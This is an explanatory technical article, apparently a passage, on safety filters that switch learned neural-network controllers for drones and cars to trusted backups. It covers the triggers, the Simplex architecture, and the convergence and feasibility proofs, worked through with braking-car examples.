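# Safe fallback controllers for learned policies: what triggers the switch to a backup, and what the triggers reveal

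## What a learned controller, a backup and a safety filter are

A learned controller, usually a neural network, is one that engineers train instead of writing its rules by hand. It takes in the measured state of a machine, such as a drone or a car, and outputs an action, such as a rotor thrust or a braking force, or a plan of actions. Ordinary training does not guarantee that this output is safe, so engineers often put a *safety filter* between the learned controller and the motors. The filter checks each *proposal*, which is the action or plan that the learned controller outputs at one time step. If a check fails, the filter rejects the proposal and applies a *backup*, which is another action, plan or controller that engineers have reason to trust. The *trigger* is the check whose failure causes the rejection.

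Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, simulated a quadcopter flying near a wall. A neural network produced a plan for the next second of flight every tenth of a second. The plans were safe for the first 0.6 seconds, then became unsafe. When the simulation applied the unsafe plans, the quadcopter hit the wall 0.3 seconds later. With a safety filter switched on, the computer rejected the network's plan at three time steps and followed the rest of an earlier accepted plan instead, which kept the quadcopter from hitting the wall.

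### The terms, for a car and a wall

A car driving straight at a wall illustrates the remaining terms. Its *state* is the set of numbers that determine its future motion for a given series of actions, here its speed and its distance to the wall. The *action* is the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. Suppose the brakes can slow the car by at most 8 metres per second every second. The *dynamics model* is the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action. For example, a tenth of a second of full braking reduces the speed by 0.8 m/s. A *constraint* is a condition that the state or the action must always meet. Here, the car must not reach the wall, and no plan may require harder braking than the brakes can deliver.

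The *horizon* is the number of future steps that a plan covers. Twenty steps of a tenth of a second make a two-second plan. The *cost* is a number that scores a plan, with lower being better. If the driver wants to park just short of the wall, each step might cost the squared distance from the parking spot plus the squared acceleration. For a plan of $N$ actions $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that the model predicts will take the car through the states $x_0, \dots, x_N$, the total is

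$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k, u_k) + J_f(x_N),$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of one step and $J_f$ is a charge on the state in which the plan ends. *Model predictive control* (MPC) searches for the cheapest plan that meets the constraints, applies only its first action, measures the new state and searches again.

A two-second plan can meet every constraint for two seconds and still leave the car moving fast just short of the wall. MPC designers prevent this by requiring each plan to end in a *terminal set*, a set of states in which a known simple controller, the *terminal controller*, can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, the terminal set can be all the states in which it is stopped short of the wall, and the terminal controller holds the brake. For machines that cannot stop, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in their safety-filter tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical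 Systems*, mention circles in which a fixed-wing aircraft can loiter and safe orbits for a spacecraft.

### Why use a network at all

MPC already respects constraints, so the main case for replacing it with a network is speed. The quadcopter in Hose and colleagues' simulation needed a new action every 100 milliseconds. Solving the optimisation problem took about 1,592 ms on a laptop processor, while running the network and checking its plan took about 0.2 ms. Part of that gap arose because the solver had to meet a terminal constraint and started each search without a good first guess. Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) measured a smaller gap in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*. On four simulated systems, a network with its filter took 0.32 to 0.46 ms per decision, while the solver averaged 12 to 35 ms. One of the four was a quadcopter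 that followed Hose and colleagues' benchmark, and there the solver averaged 21.6 ms. The network's advantage evidently depends a good deal on the solver's settings and the processor. Averages also understate that advantage, because a controller that runs in real time has to meet its deadline at every step. On a robot arm, the solver's times averaged 35 ms with a standard deviation of 270 ms.

The argument against simple hand-written rules is that they perform poorly. "Brake fully whenever the wall is within 30 metres" takes no time to compute and prevents collisions at moderate speeds, but it would make parking impossible. In a related comparison, Clement and colleagues had the controller follow a safe but poor initial plan without replanning. Its average cost was 11 to 71% above that of MPC, depending on the system. When a network could propose better plans along the way, the excess fell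 to between 0.1 and 5.3%.

A network can match the solver closely on average and still control the car badly. Training by imitation minimises the average difference between the network's plans and the solver's over a large sample of states. That average can be low despite a few large errors, and even a small error matters if the car is close to the wall. The network's actions also determine which states come next. If it brakes slightly late, the car enters a state that the training sample may cover less well, where the next error can be larger.

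Hose and colleagues started their quadcopter only from states in which MPC had a solution, but the *unfiltered policy*, the network with no safety filter, still violated a constraint in 15.2% of runs. A learned controller can also perform badly when the machine changes. In a simulation in *Safety Meets Speed* (2025), a quadrotor's mass increased from 1 to 1.2 kg. With a neural controller that did not adapt to the change, errors accumulated and the quadrotor strayed visibly from its path.

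Clement and colleagues found a starker case on their robot arm, although the failure there was in performance. Networks trained by imitation never reached the target. The arm started at rest in all the training data, so the networks had seen no plans that begin with the arm already moving, which were the only plans they had to produce after the first step. A recurrent network trained on the same starting states, but with penalties on the simulated outcome of its own plans, reached the target in 91.3% of runs without a filter.

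### Safe now and still recoverable

A car one metre from a wall at 10 m/s has not crashed. It meets every constraint. It also cannot avoid crashing, because stopping from speed $v$ with maximum braking $a$ takes a distance of $v^2/(2a)$, which here is 6.25 metres. At distance $d$ the highest speed from which the car can still stop is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{2ad},$$

or 4 m/s at one metre, about the pace of a jogger.

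Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car two feet from a wall, traveling towards it at 100 miles per hour. They call all the states that currently meet the constraints the *constraint set*, and use *safe set* for a smaller set inside it within which a suitable controller can keep the system indefinitely. In the car example, states in the constraint set but outside the largest possible safe set are *inevitable collision states*. A safety filter has to act before the car reaches one of these states, because after that no controller can prevent the collision.

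Whether a state is recoverable depends on the backup. If the backup brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 8, the car needs twice the distance to stop, so the filter has to step in earlier even though the network is the same. The largest safe set that any controller could achieve within the machine's limits is called the *viability kernel*. For a car and a wall, it follows from the formula above. For a machine with ten or more state variables, engineers often cannot compute it, so many filters test one state at a time. They simulate the backup from that state and check that the trajectory meets the constraints and ends in a terminal set. This takes little computation, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the simulated trajectory gets longer.

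### Monitor and intervention

A safety filter has two parts besides the backup. The *monitor* evaluates the current state and the learned controller's proposed action, often by computing a safety margin, a single number that falls as danger grows. The *intervention* determines which action reaches the motors.

A safety filter can replace an unsafe proposal or modify it. Suppose that the network proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², and that the car stays recoverable only if it accelerates at no more than 0.5 m/s². A filter that replaces proposals applies the backup, which may mean braking at 8 m/s². A filter that modifies proposals applies 0.5 m/s², the safe action $u$ closest to the proposed action $u_{\text{prop}}$. It usually finds $u$ by minimising $\|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2$ over the actions that pass a safety condition. Replacement can make the controls chatter between network and backup,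 which wears out actuators and annoys passengers. Modification gives a smoother ride, but it typically needs derivatives of the safety condition and an optimisation at every step, so it takes more computation.

The choice between replacing and modifying an action also affects what an engineer can learn from a log. The filter can log each replacement as a distinct event, along with the check that failed. A modification may be anything from a one per cent change to a full reversal, and a count treats them all alike. Even the count of replacements depends on when the filter is designed to return control to the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched filters, which return control as soon as the danger condition clears, from latched ones, which keep the backup in control until a separate release condition is met. One bad proposal could show up as one overridden time step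 or as fifty, so an *intervention rate* means little unless the reader knows whether it is the share of time steps or the share of whole runs in which the filter overrides the learned controller.

Engineers can also set how cautious the monitor is. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) defines families of filters ordered by conservatism. Whatever the learned controller proposes, a more conservative filter in the family leaves at least as much safety margin as a less conservative one. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters use a simpler, binary intervention rule, and researchers have put much less effort into the intervention rule than into the safe policies.

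### The Simplex architecture

Switching from an untrusted controller to a trusted backup goes back to the Simplex architecture, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s to make software upgrades safer. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes how factories and defence systems could upgrade their software while running, even if the new software contained errors. In one of its examples, a line manager refuses a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code shut the process down. Under Simplex, the new module runs alongside a trusted safety unit, which handles the module's communication with the rest of the system and can hold the system in a safe operating state. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted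 pendulum while audience members inserted bugs of their choice into the control software, and the bugs could not degrade the control. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the plainest statement of the decision rule, which is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others.

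Under that rule, the monitor only has to establish that the simple controller can still handle the state that follows a command. It does not have to establish that the command is correct, which may be impossible for a complex controller. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller was supposed to stay within the range of flight that the secondary one could stabilise. The design carries over almost unchanged when the complex controller is a neural network. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) still uses it, with a primary controller that may be "AI-enabled" and a backup that takes over when an action looks unsafe.

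### Three triggers, and what a record of them describes

Hose and colleagues use a filter that checks whole plans, as do Clement and colleagues. The backup is a *stored backup plan*, which is the last accepted plan with its first action removed and one action from the terminal controller added at the end. The filter runs each newly proposed plan through the dynamics model and can reject it on one or more of three triggers.

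- A *state-constraint violation* fires when the predicted trajectory leaves the allowed states within the horizon, for instance because the car would pass through the wall at the twelfth step.
- A *terminal-set miss* fires when the predicted trajectory does not end in the terminal set, for instance because the car is still rolling after two seconds.
- A *cost rejection* fires when the proposal costs more than the stored backup plan, plus any tolerance that the designer allows, even if the proposal is perfectly safe.

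The filter can log one of these triggers because the plan is too short, even when the network has made no mistake. For example, with full braking at 8 m/s², a two-second plan can bring the car to rest from 16 m/s at most. If the plan holds 16 m/s for even one step before braking, it ends with the car still rolling, and the filter records a terminal-set miss even if the wall is 200 metres away. If the network and the filter use a three-second horizon instead, the same driving passes because the plan is long enough to include the full stop.

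Cost rejections raise the problem in another form, because the test compares the network's plan with the backup's and can reject a good plan when the stored one is slightly better. Clement and colleagues found that on their robot arm a strict cost test rejected nearly all proposals, while a test with a small tolerance accepted nearly all. How often a filter intervenes also depends on its design. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters by the set of states in which each leaves the controller's action unchanged, and a filter with a larger set intervenes less often on the same controller.

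Before a trigger record can count as evidence about learned controllers, we need to know whether it reflects the network, the backup or the test. The most direct check is to run the unfiltered policy from the same starting states. If it crashes, the filter was catching a real failure of the network. If it arrives safely, at least some of the rejections were false alarms or were about performance rather than safety.

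## What is proved about switching to a stored backup plan

In a paper first posted in April 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, Hose and colleagues proved that, under four assumptions, a machine whose filter falls back on a stored backup plan never breaks a constraint and eventually converges to its target, however bad the network is. The proof separates the filter's rejections that concern safety from those that concern performance. The theorem would hold even for a network with random weights, but the machine would then follow its backup most of the time.

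The acceptance rule predates its use with neural networks. An MPC solver for a nonlinear system often runs out of time before it finds the best plan, so control theorists asked what conditions an unfinished plan must meet for the controller to remain trustworthy. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright (2011), in *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust*, give two main ones. The plan must satisfy all the constraints, and its objective value must be no higher than that of the *warm start*, their name for the stored backup plan. Any algorithm may produce the plan, and Hose and colleagues use a neural network in place of the solver.

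### One time step of the algorithm

Write $f$ for the dynamics model, so that $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the allowed states, $\mathcal{U}$ the allowed actions, $\mathcal{X}_f$ the terminal set, which lies inside $\mathcal{X}$, and $\kappa_f$ the terminal controller. A bold $\mathbf{u}$ stands for a whole plan $(u_0, \dots, u_{N-1})$. From a measured state $x$, the *admissible* plans are

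$$\mathcal{A}(x) = \{\mathbf{u} : x_0 = x,\; u_k \in \mathcal{U} \text{ and } x_k \in \mathcal{X} \text{ for } k = 0, \dots, N-1,\; x_N \in \mathcal{X}_f\}.$$

The cost $J(x, \mathbf{u})$ is the previous section's sum of the step costs $\ell(x_k, u_k)$ and the terminal cost $J_f(x_N)$, with the starting state $x$ now included in the notation.

The computer always holds one stored backup plan, $\tilde{\mathbf{u}}$. At every time step it does the following.

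1. It measures the state $x$.
2. It runs the network, which maps $x$ to a proposal $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ of $N$ actions.
3. It simulates the proposal forward through $f$, which gives the predicted states and the cost.
4. It checks whether $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ is in $\mathcal{A}(x)$. If a predicted state is not allowed, or the last one is outside the terminal set, it keeps $\tilde{\mathbf{u}}$.
5. If the proposal is admissible, it compares $J(x, \hat{\mathbf{u}})$ with $J(x, \tilde{\mathbf{u}})$ and keeps the cheaper plan.
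6. It sends the first action of the plan it kept to the motors.
7. It builds the next backup from that plan by dropping the first action and adding one action of the terminal controller at the end: $(u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}, \kappa_f(x_N))$.

The filter adds one forward simulation to the network's running time, and nothing in the loop searches for a plan, so the time per step hardly varies. The filter has no separate trigger for impossible actions because Hose and colleagues define the network so that its outputs always lie within the actuator limits.

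The algorithm never tests the backup. If it rejects the network's output at every step from some point on, the computer carries out the last good plan one action at a time. After $N$ consecutive rejections, every action left in the stored plan comes from the terminal controller. For the quadcopter, which uses ten steps of a tenth of a second each, this takes one second.

### Four plans for a braking car

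A car starts at 0 m, moving at 10 m/s towards a wall at 21 m. The driver wants to stop at 10 m. The car can brake at up to 5 m/s², and each plan has three one-second steps. The terminal set is all states in which the car is stationary before the wall. One second at constant acceleration $a$ takes the car from position $p$ and speed $v$ to position $p + v + a/2$ and speed $v + a$. The stored backup is $(-5, -5, 0)$, which brakes fully for two seconds and then keeps the car still.

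| Accelerations (m/s²) | Positions after 1, 2 and 3 s (m) | Final speed (m/s) | Role or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5, −5, 0 | 7.5, 10, 10 | 0 | stored backup |
| 0, 0, 0 | 10, 20, 30 | 10 | state-constraint violation |
| −5, 0, 0 | 7.5, 12.5, 17.5 | 5 | terminal-set miss |
| −4, −4, −2 | 8, 12, 13 | 0 | cost rejection |

The plan $(0, 0, 0)$ takes the car nine metres past the wall, and any sensible filter would reject it, but the logged reason depends on the implementation. Under a strict reading, the definition of $\mathcal{A}(x)$ applies only the terminal condition to the last predicted state, which is the only state where the car is past the wall. Software that follows this definition exactly would log the collision as a terminal-set miss, while software that also checks the last state against the wall would also log a state-constraint violation.

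The plan $(-5, 0, 0)$ would not force a collision. It leaves the car at 17.5 m and 5 m/s, and a fourth second of full braking would stop it at 20 m, one metre short of the wall. The filter rejects the plan because its three steps end before the car stops.

With $(-4, -4, -2)$ the car stops safely at 13 m, so the plan passes both safety tests. If plans are compared by the sum of squared distances from the goal after each second, this plan totals $4 + 4 + 9 = 17$ and the backup totals $6.25$. (Counting the starting position adds 100 to both.) The filter keeps the backup because it stops the car closer to the goal.

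Now suppose the computer has applied the backup's first action. The car is at 7.5 m, moving at 5 m/s, and the new backup is $(-5, 0, 0)$. This backup stops the car at 10 m, although the filter would have rejected it from the starting point.

The example illustrates the tests but not the convergence proof. The proof requires a terminal controller that moves the machine towards its target, whereas holding the brake keeps the car at 13 m permanently.

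### Why an admissible backup always exists

The safety half of the proof needs one property of the terminal set. From any state $x$ in it, the terminal controller must choose an allowed action and keep the system in the set:

$$x \in \mathcal{X}_f \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa_f(x) \in \mathcal{U} \;\text{ and }\; f(x, \kappa_f(x)) \in \mathcal{X}_f.$$

The argument is by induction over time steps. Assume that the first backup is admissible, and suppose that the backup at time $t$ is admissible. The computer then keeps an admissible plan at time $t$, because it keeps either that backup or a proposal that passed the check in step 4. The computer applies the plan's first action, and if the model is exact, the machine reaches the predicted state $x_1$.

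From $x_1$ the new backup runs through $x_2, \dots, x_N$, the states the old plan would have visited, and all of them are allowed. The old plan ended in the terminal set, so the added action $\kappa_f(x_N)$ is allowed and leads to another state in the terminal set. All $N$ actions and all states of the new backup are therefore allowed, and it ends in the terminal set, so it is admissible at time $t+1$. By induction the computer has an admissible plan at every step, a property control theorists call *recursive feasibility*. The first state of an admissible plan is the machine's present state, and its first action is the one the motors carry out, so the machine never breaks a constraint.

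The state test checks the plan across the whole horizon. Without it, a drone's plan could pass through a pillar and still end in a stable hover on the far side.

The terminal test covers all the time after the horizon because it rules out plans that end short of the wall but at a speed too high to stop before hitting it.

The induction does not use the cost. Hose and colleagues point out that the machine would remain as safe if an engineer removed the cost test and always applied admissible proposals. A logged cost rejection therefore did not prevent a violation if the same plan passed the other two tests.

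### Why the machine reaches its target

A controller can have an admissible plan at every step and still never reach its goal. Suppose a drone is hovering away from its destination, and its network always proposes waiting one step and then flying there. Each plan avoids every obstacle and ends in the terminal set. But the computer applies only the first action of each plan, which is always to wait, so without a cost test the drone never leaves.

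With the cost test, the drone can wait only once. After the first wait, the stored backup is the rest of that plan, which is to fly immediately. This has a lower cost than a new proposal to wait and then fly, so the filter keeps the backup.

The general proof needs two more conditions. The step cost $\ell(x, u)$ must be at least some function of the distance to the target that is zero only at the target and grows without limit. Inside the terminal set, each step of the terminal controller must also reduce the terminal cost by at least the cost of that step:

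$$J_f(f(x, \kappa_f(x))) - J_f(x) \le -\ell(x, \kappa_f(x)).$$

The second condition makes $J_f(x)$ an upper bound on the total cost the terminal controller will accumulate from $x$ onwards. The parked car does not satisfy this condition, because each second at 13 m adds a cost of 9 while the terminal cost does not change.

Let $V_t$ be the cost of the plan that the computer keeps at time $t$, and $\ell_t$ the cost of the step that it then carries out. Building the next backup removes $\ell_t$ from the sum, adds one step at the end and replaces the terminal cost:

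$$J(x(t+1), \tilde{\mathbf{u}}(t+1)) = V_t - \ell_t + \big[\ell(x_N, \kappa_f(x_N)) + J_f(x_{N+1}) - J_f(x_N)\big].$$

By the condition on the terminal cost, the bracket is at most zero. The plan that the computer keeps at time $t+1$ costs no more than this backup, because the cost test keeps the cheaper of the two. Hence

$$V_{t+1} \le V_t - \ell_t.$$

Adding up these inequalities from time 0 to time $T$ gives $\sum_{t<T} \ell_t \le V_0 - V_T \le V_0$. The step costs are never negative and their total stays finite, so they shrink to zero, and so does the distance to the target. By the same inequality, the total cost of the run never exceeds the predicted cost of the first plan.

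Convergence is a weaker property than *asymptotic stability*, which also requires that a machine starting near its target stays near it. Under the theorem, a drone could start at its target, fly a wide loop because its first plan contained one, and come back. Pannocchia and colleagues exclude this with a third condition, that close to the target a plan's objective value may not exceed $J_f(x)$. Since $J_f$ is zero at the target, no loop starting there meets the condition. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, keep the condition and explain that it forces the planned actions to shrink as the machine nears the target. Hose and colleagues leave it out of their algorithm but note a simple substitute, switching to the terminal controller once the machine enters the terminal set.

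### A tolerance that shrinks near the target

The strict cost test works badly near the target. There the proposal and the backup both cost almost nothing, and a proposal can lose by an amount with no practical meaning. Clement and colleagues, in their revision of November 2026, therefore accept an admissible proposal if

$$J(x_t, \hat{\mathbf{u}}) \le J(x_t, \tilde{\mathbf{u}}) + \epsilon_t.$$

The convergence proof no longer holds if we make the obvious choice, a small constant $\epsilon$. The inequality for the kept plans becomes $V_{t+1} \le V_t - \ell_t + \epsilon$, so once a step costs less than $\epsilon$, the plan's cost no longer has to fall. If the hovering drone is so close to its destination that waiting one step costs less than $\epsilon$, then "wait, then fly" passes every time and the drone never arrives. Summing the inequalities shows only that the long-run average step cost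 is at most about $\epsilon$.

Clement and colleagues tie the tolerance to the cost of the step that the machine has just taken:

$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \min\{\bar\epsilon,\; \eta\,\ell_t\}, \qquad \epsilon_0 = \bar\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le \eta < 1.$$

The constant $\bar\epsilon$ caps the tolerance, and $\eta$ keeps it below the preceding step cost. The safety proof needs no change, since every proposal must still be admissible. For convergence, the next backup costs at most $V_t - \ell_t$, as before, and the plan that the computer keeps can cost more than that by no more than $\eta\,\ell_t$. So

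$$V_{t+1} \le V_t - \ell_t + \eta\,\ell_t = V_t - (1 - \eta)\,\ell_t.$$

The cost still falls at every step by a fixed fraction of the step cost. Summing over the steps gives $\sum_t \ell_t \le V_0/(1-\eta)$, which is finite, so the rest of the argument still holds. In the drone's case, the backup that flies at once has a lower cost than waiting again. The difference is at least the full cost of one wait, and the tolerance is at most the fraction $\eta$ of that cost, so the filter rejects the second wait however close the drone is.

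The experiments used $\eta = 0.9$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0.01$. With these values, the cap applies when a step costs more than about 0.011. Below that, the tolerance shrinks in proportion to the step's cost. With this tolerance, the proof gives a looser limit on the total cost of a run, $10\,V_0$ instead of $V_0$. The cap gives a better limit for short runs. Over the 100 decisions of one test run, the tolerances can add at most 1 to the total.

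Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, found the same contrast between constant and shrinking slack in a setting without a stored backup. They assume that an admissible plan's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most $\eta\|x\|^2 + \beta$, where $\|x\|$ is the distance to the target. If $\beta$ is zero and $\eta$ is small enough, the system converges to the target. If $\beta$ is positive, their theorem guarantees only that the system ends up within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\beta}$, so halving this distance requires reducing $\beta$ to a quarter of its value.

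The condition used by Wang and colleagues is much harder to check than the one used by Clement and colleagues. A filter with a stored backup compares two costs that it has just computed. The cost of the best possible plan, however, is generally unknown unless a solver finds it, so Wang and colleagues have to bound the excess over that cost in advance for a whole region of states. Part of their bound rests on random samples, and they note that a bound that may fail at some states does not by itself establish convergence.

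### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the model is exact, since the induction takes the machine's next state to be the predicted $x_1$. Suppose the plan specifies braking at 5 m/s² but the car's brakes deliver only 4. After the first second of the backup $(-5, -5, 0)$, the car is at 8 m and 6 m/s, where the model predicted 7.5 m and 5 m/s. The next backup, $(-5, 0, 0)$, should have stopped the car, but from this state the model predicts that it ends with the car still rolling at 1 m/s. The backup is therefore no longer admissible, and the algorithm would follow it without a check. The car has plenty of road left and is in no immediate danger, but it has lost its guarantee.

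If the proposal and the backup both fail, Clement and colleagues' program tries once to solve the full MPC problem and records a failure if that doesn't work. It never had to do this in their main simulations, where the simulated machine behaved exactly as the filter's model predicted.

The assumption of exact measurement fails in much the same way. If the filter has the wrong position for the machine, it simulates both plans from the wrong place. The proofs also cover only the sampled instants, so a designer has to leave some margin for what happens between them.

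Part of the convergence result still holds under small disturbances and measurement errors. Pannocchia and colleagues proved this for their version of the rule, with the added condition near the target. For systems with state constraints, they had to assume that a small shift in the state requires only a small repair to the plan. Allan and colleagues dropped that assumption but replaced hard limits on the state with penalties in the objective function, arguing that no controller can guarantee hard limits once disturbances act. Their theorem establishes that some positive error bound exists but doesn't give its size, so an engineer can't use it alone to determine whether a drone will clear a wall in a gust of wind.

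The terminal set must also be valid, which engineers often cannot fully verify for nonlinear machines. The designer usually linearizes the model around the target, then computes a linear controller $\kappa_f(x) = Kx$ and a quadratic terminal cost $J_f(x) = x^\top P x$ that falls a little faster than the proof requires. The terminal set is the ellipsoid $x^\top P x \le \alpha^2$, with $\alpha$ small enough that the extra decrease absorbs the linearization error. Clement and colleagues proved that their terminal set meets the conditions for a vehicle with a linear model, and they certified one for the robot arm. For the quadcopter and a chain of masses, they tested a dense sample of states in the set, so the guarantee for those two systems depends on no state between the samples failing the conditions.

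Finally, the induction requires an admissible first plan. Hose and colleagues list several ways to get one. A machine at rest in a steady state can usually plan to stay there, and if engineers know the starting state in advance, they can solve the MPC problem before the run. The network's first proposal also works if it passes the two safety tests. If it fails, they suggest that in practice engineers could apply the network's actions unprotected until one of its plans passes, after which the guarantee holds. Until then, the machine has no guarantee, even though the network is known to be producing bad plans. Wang and colleagues object that finding the first plan may require solving the same problem that the network was meant to avoid. Their own method repairs an inadmissible proposal by solving a series of easier, convex optimisation problems. Clement and colleagues started each filtered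 run in their main tests from a plan that a solver had found, so those tests don't address this difficulty.

### When a network always passes the safety tests

The theorem holds for a useless network, but a machine that keeps replaying its backup gains nothing from having a network. Hose and colleagues therefore also give a condition under which the filter never rejects a proposal on safety grounds. It relies on *robust MPC*, a form of MPC that chooses only plans with some room for error. Suppose that every plan $\mathbf{u}^{\text{rob}}(x)$ from the robust MPC stays admissible when each of its actions changes by up to $\varepsilon$:

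$$\mathbf{u}^{\text{rob}}(x) + \mathbf{d} \in \mathcal{A}(x) \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{d} \text{ whose entries are all at most } \varepsilon \text{ in size}.$$

Suppose that, at every state where the robust MPC has a solution, each action in the network's plan is within $\varepsilon$ of the robust MPC's action. Then the network's plan is admissible at all of those states, because the difference between the two plans is one of the permitted changes $\mathbf{d}$.

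The terminal set needs some width for this to work, as the braking car shows. If the set contains only exact standstill, the slightest error in one acceleration leaves the car rolling, so no plan has any room for error. The set would have to include slow speeds from which the terminal controller can still stop the car.

Robust MPC obtains its room by shrinking the constraints. Let $\tilde\varepsilon$ be the largest change in the next state that an action error of $\varepsilon$ can cause, and let $L$ be a bound on how much one step of the dynamics can magnify a difference between two states. In the simplest method, the predicted state after $k$ steps must keep a margin of

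$$\tilde\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

from the original limits. With $L = 1$ the margin after ten steps is $10\,\tilde\varepsilon$. With $L = 1.2$ it is about $26\,\tilde\varepsilon$, and with $L = 1.5$ about $113\,\tilde\varepsilon$. Margins soon use up the available space unless $\varepsilon$ is tiny, and Hose and colleagues remark that earlier work with this method typically required a smaller network error than anyone achieves in practice. In their own simulations they used a refined version, which assumes that a feedback controller corrects part of the error along the way.

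The paper does not show that its networks meet the condition everywhere. The quadcopter's network evidently did not, since its plan was admissible from only 72% of the test states. The paper instead uses the result to guide training. A network that imitates a robust MPC learns plans with a margin, so its plans can contain small errors and still be admissible.

The result also implies that if the filter rejects a proposal for violating a state constraint or missing the terminal set, at a state where the robust MPC has a solution, then at least one action in the network's plan is off by more than $\varepsilon$. Such a rejection reveals a real imitation error, but the rejected plan would not necessarily have crashed the machine, as the car's plan $(-5, 0, 0)$ demonstrates.

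Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, do without the filter. They treat the network's error as a bounded disturbance on the action, design the robust MPC to withstand it, and certify before deployment that the error stays within the bound. The certificate depends on how densely the training data cover the states and on how fast the outputs of the MPC and the network can change from one state to the next. If neither output can change much between nearby training points, a network that is accurate at those points is also accurate between them.

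Alsmeier and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulation on a chemical reactor with four state variables. Larger systems need far more data. The quadcopter has ten state variables, so Hose and colleagues' 9.6 million training points are equivalent to a grid with roughly five points per variable. Halving the grid spacing would take about a thousand times as many points, or about ten billion. An online filter doesn't need this coverage because it checks only the plan it is given.

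A network that meets the error bound everywhere can still have many rejections in its log, because the bound concerns admissibility and the stored backup may have a slightly lower objective value at step after step.

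## What is proved about other backups and other triggers

A filter can store a backup plan only if the network outputs whole plans. Many learned controllers output only the next action, so a filter for them needs another source for its backup. It can search for a new plan at every step, simulate a fixed backup controller, or run a second controller alongside the learned one. These designs differ in what triggers the filter and in what their guarantees assume.

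### Searching for the nearest safe action

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, solve an MPC problem at every step, but the problem contains no goal. Its only objective is to stay close to the proposed action $u_{\text{prop}}$:

$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{prop}}\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0 = x,\; x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k),\; x_k \in \mathcal{X},\; u_k \in \mathcal{U},\; (x_k, u_k) \in \mathcal{Z},\; x_N \in \mathcal{X}_f.$$

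Here $\mathcal{Z}$ contains the states and actions for which the model is accurate. The motors receive $u_0$. If some admissible plan begins with the proposal, the minimum is zero and the filter applies the proposal unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change to the proposal that allows an admissible plan.

The braking car from the previous section shows how the predictive safety filter differs from checking the network's plan. The car moves at 10 m/s, 21 m from a wall, and can brake at up to 5 m/s² over three one-second steps. The stored-plan filter rejected the plan $(0, 0, 0)$ because it ends beyond the wall. But the car can safely coast for the first second, then brake fully for two seconds and stop after 20 m. The predictive safety filter computes this continuation itself, so it accepts the first action.

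Suppose the network proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². After one second the car would be moving at 12 m/s, too fast to stop in the two remaining steps. The filter makes the car coast instead, and the log records a change of 2 m/s². The change would be the same if the wall were 200 m away, because a three-step plan would still be too short for the car to accelerate and then stop. With a four-step plan, the filter would allow the full 2 m/s² in front of the distant wall and only about 0.33 m/s² in front of the near one.

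The solver therefore gives the size of the change rather than a list of reasons for it. It imposes all the constraints together on a plan it constructs itself, so it never checks the network's proposal against each constraint separately. An engineer could look up which constraints are at their limits in the solution, but there may be several. In the three-step example, the brakes are at their limit in both later steps, and the terminal condition also has no slack.

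Sometimes the problem has no solution, because Wabersich and Zeilinger require less of the terminal set than Hose and colleagues do. The terminal controller must keep the machine within its constraints from then on, but the machine may leave the terminal set. For an aircraft in a holding pattern, the terminal set could be a short arc of the circle. A plan that ends on the arc is safe, but extending it by one action may take the aircraft off the arc, so there may be no valid plan of full length. The filter then solves the problem with a horizon one step shorter. The rest of the last plan always solves this shorter problem. If the failures continue, the horizon shrinks to zero and the terminal controller takes over.

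The full version allows for an inexact model by making the constraints tighter at later steps of the plan, as robust MPC does. The margin is the same kind of sum as in the previous section, but with $L$ replaced by a number below 1 that describes how quickly some feedback controller could shrink a deviation from the plan. If that controller could remove 10% of the deviation per step, the margin would never exceed ten times its value after the first step, however long the plan. For the proof to hold, such a controller only has to exist, and the filter doesn't have to run it. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, provided that the model's errors stay within their assumed bounds with that probability. The full version also keeps plans out of regions where the model is too uncertain, so it may change a harmless action only because there is little data about what happens next.

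### Simulating a fixed backup controller

A *backup control barrier function* avoids the search for a plan. The filter simulates one fixed backup controller from the present state for a set time and checks that the trajectory stays safe and ends in the terminal set, here called the *base set*. Let $h(x)$ be the smallest safety margin along this trajectory, including the margin by which it ends inside the base set. The filter then applies the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

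$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero.

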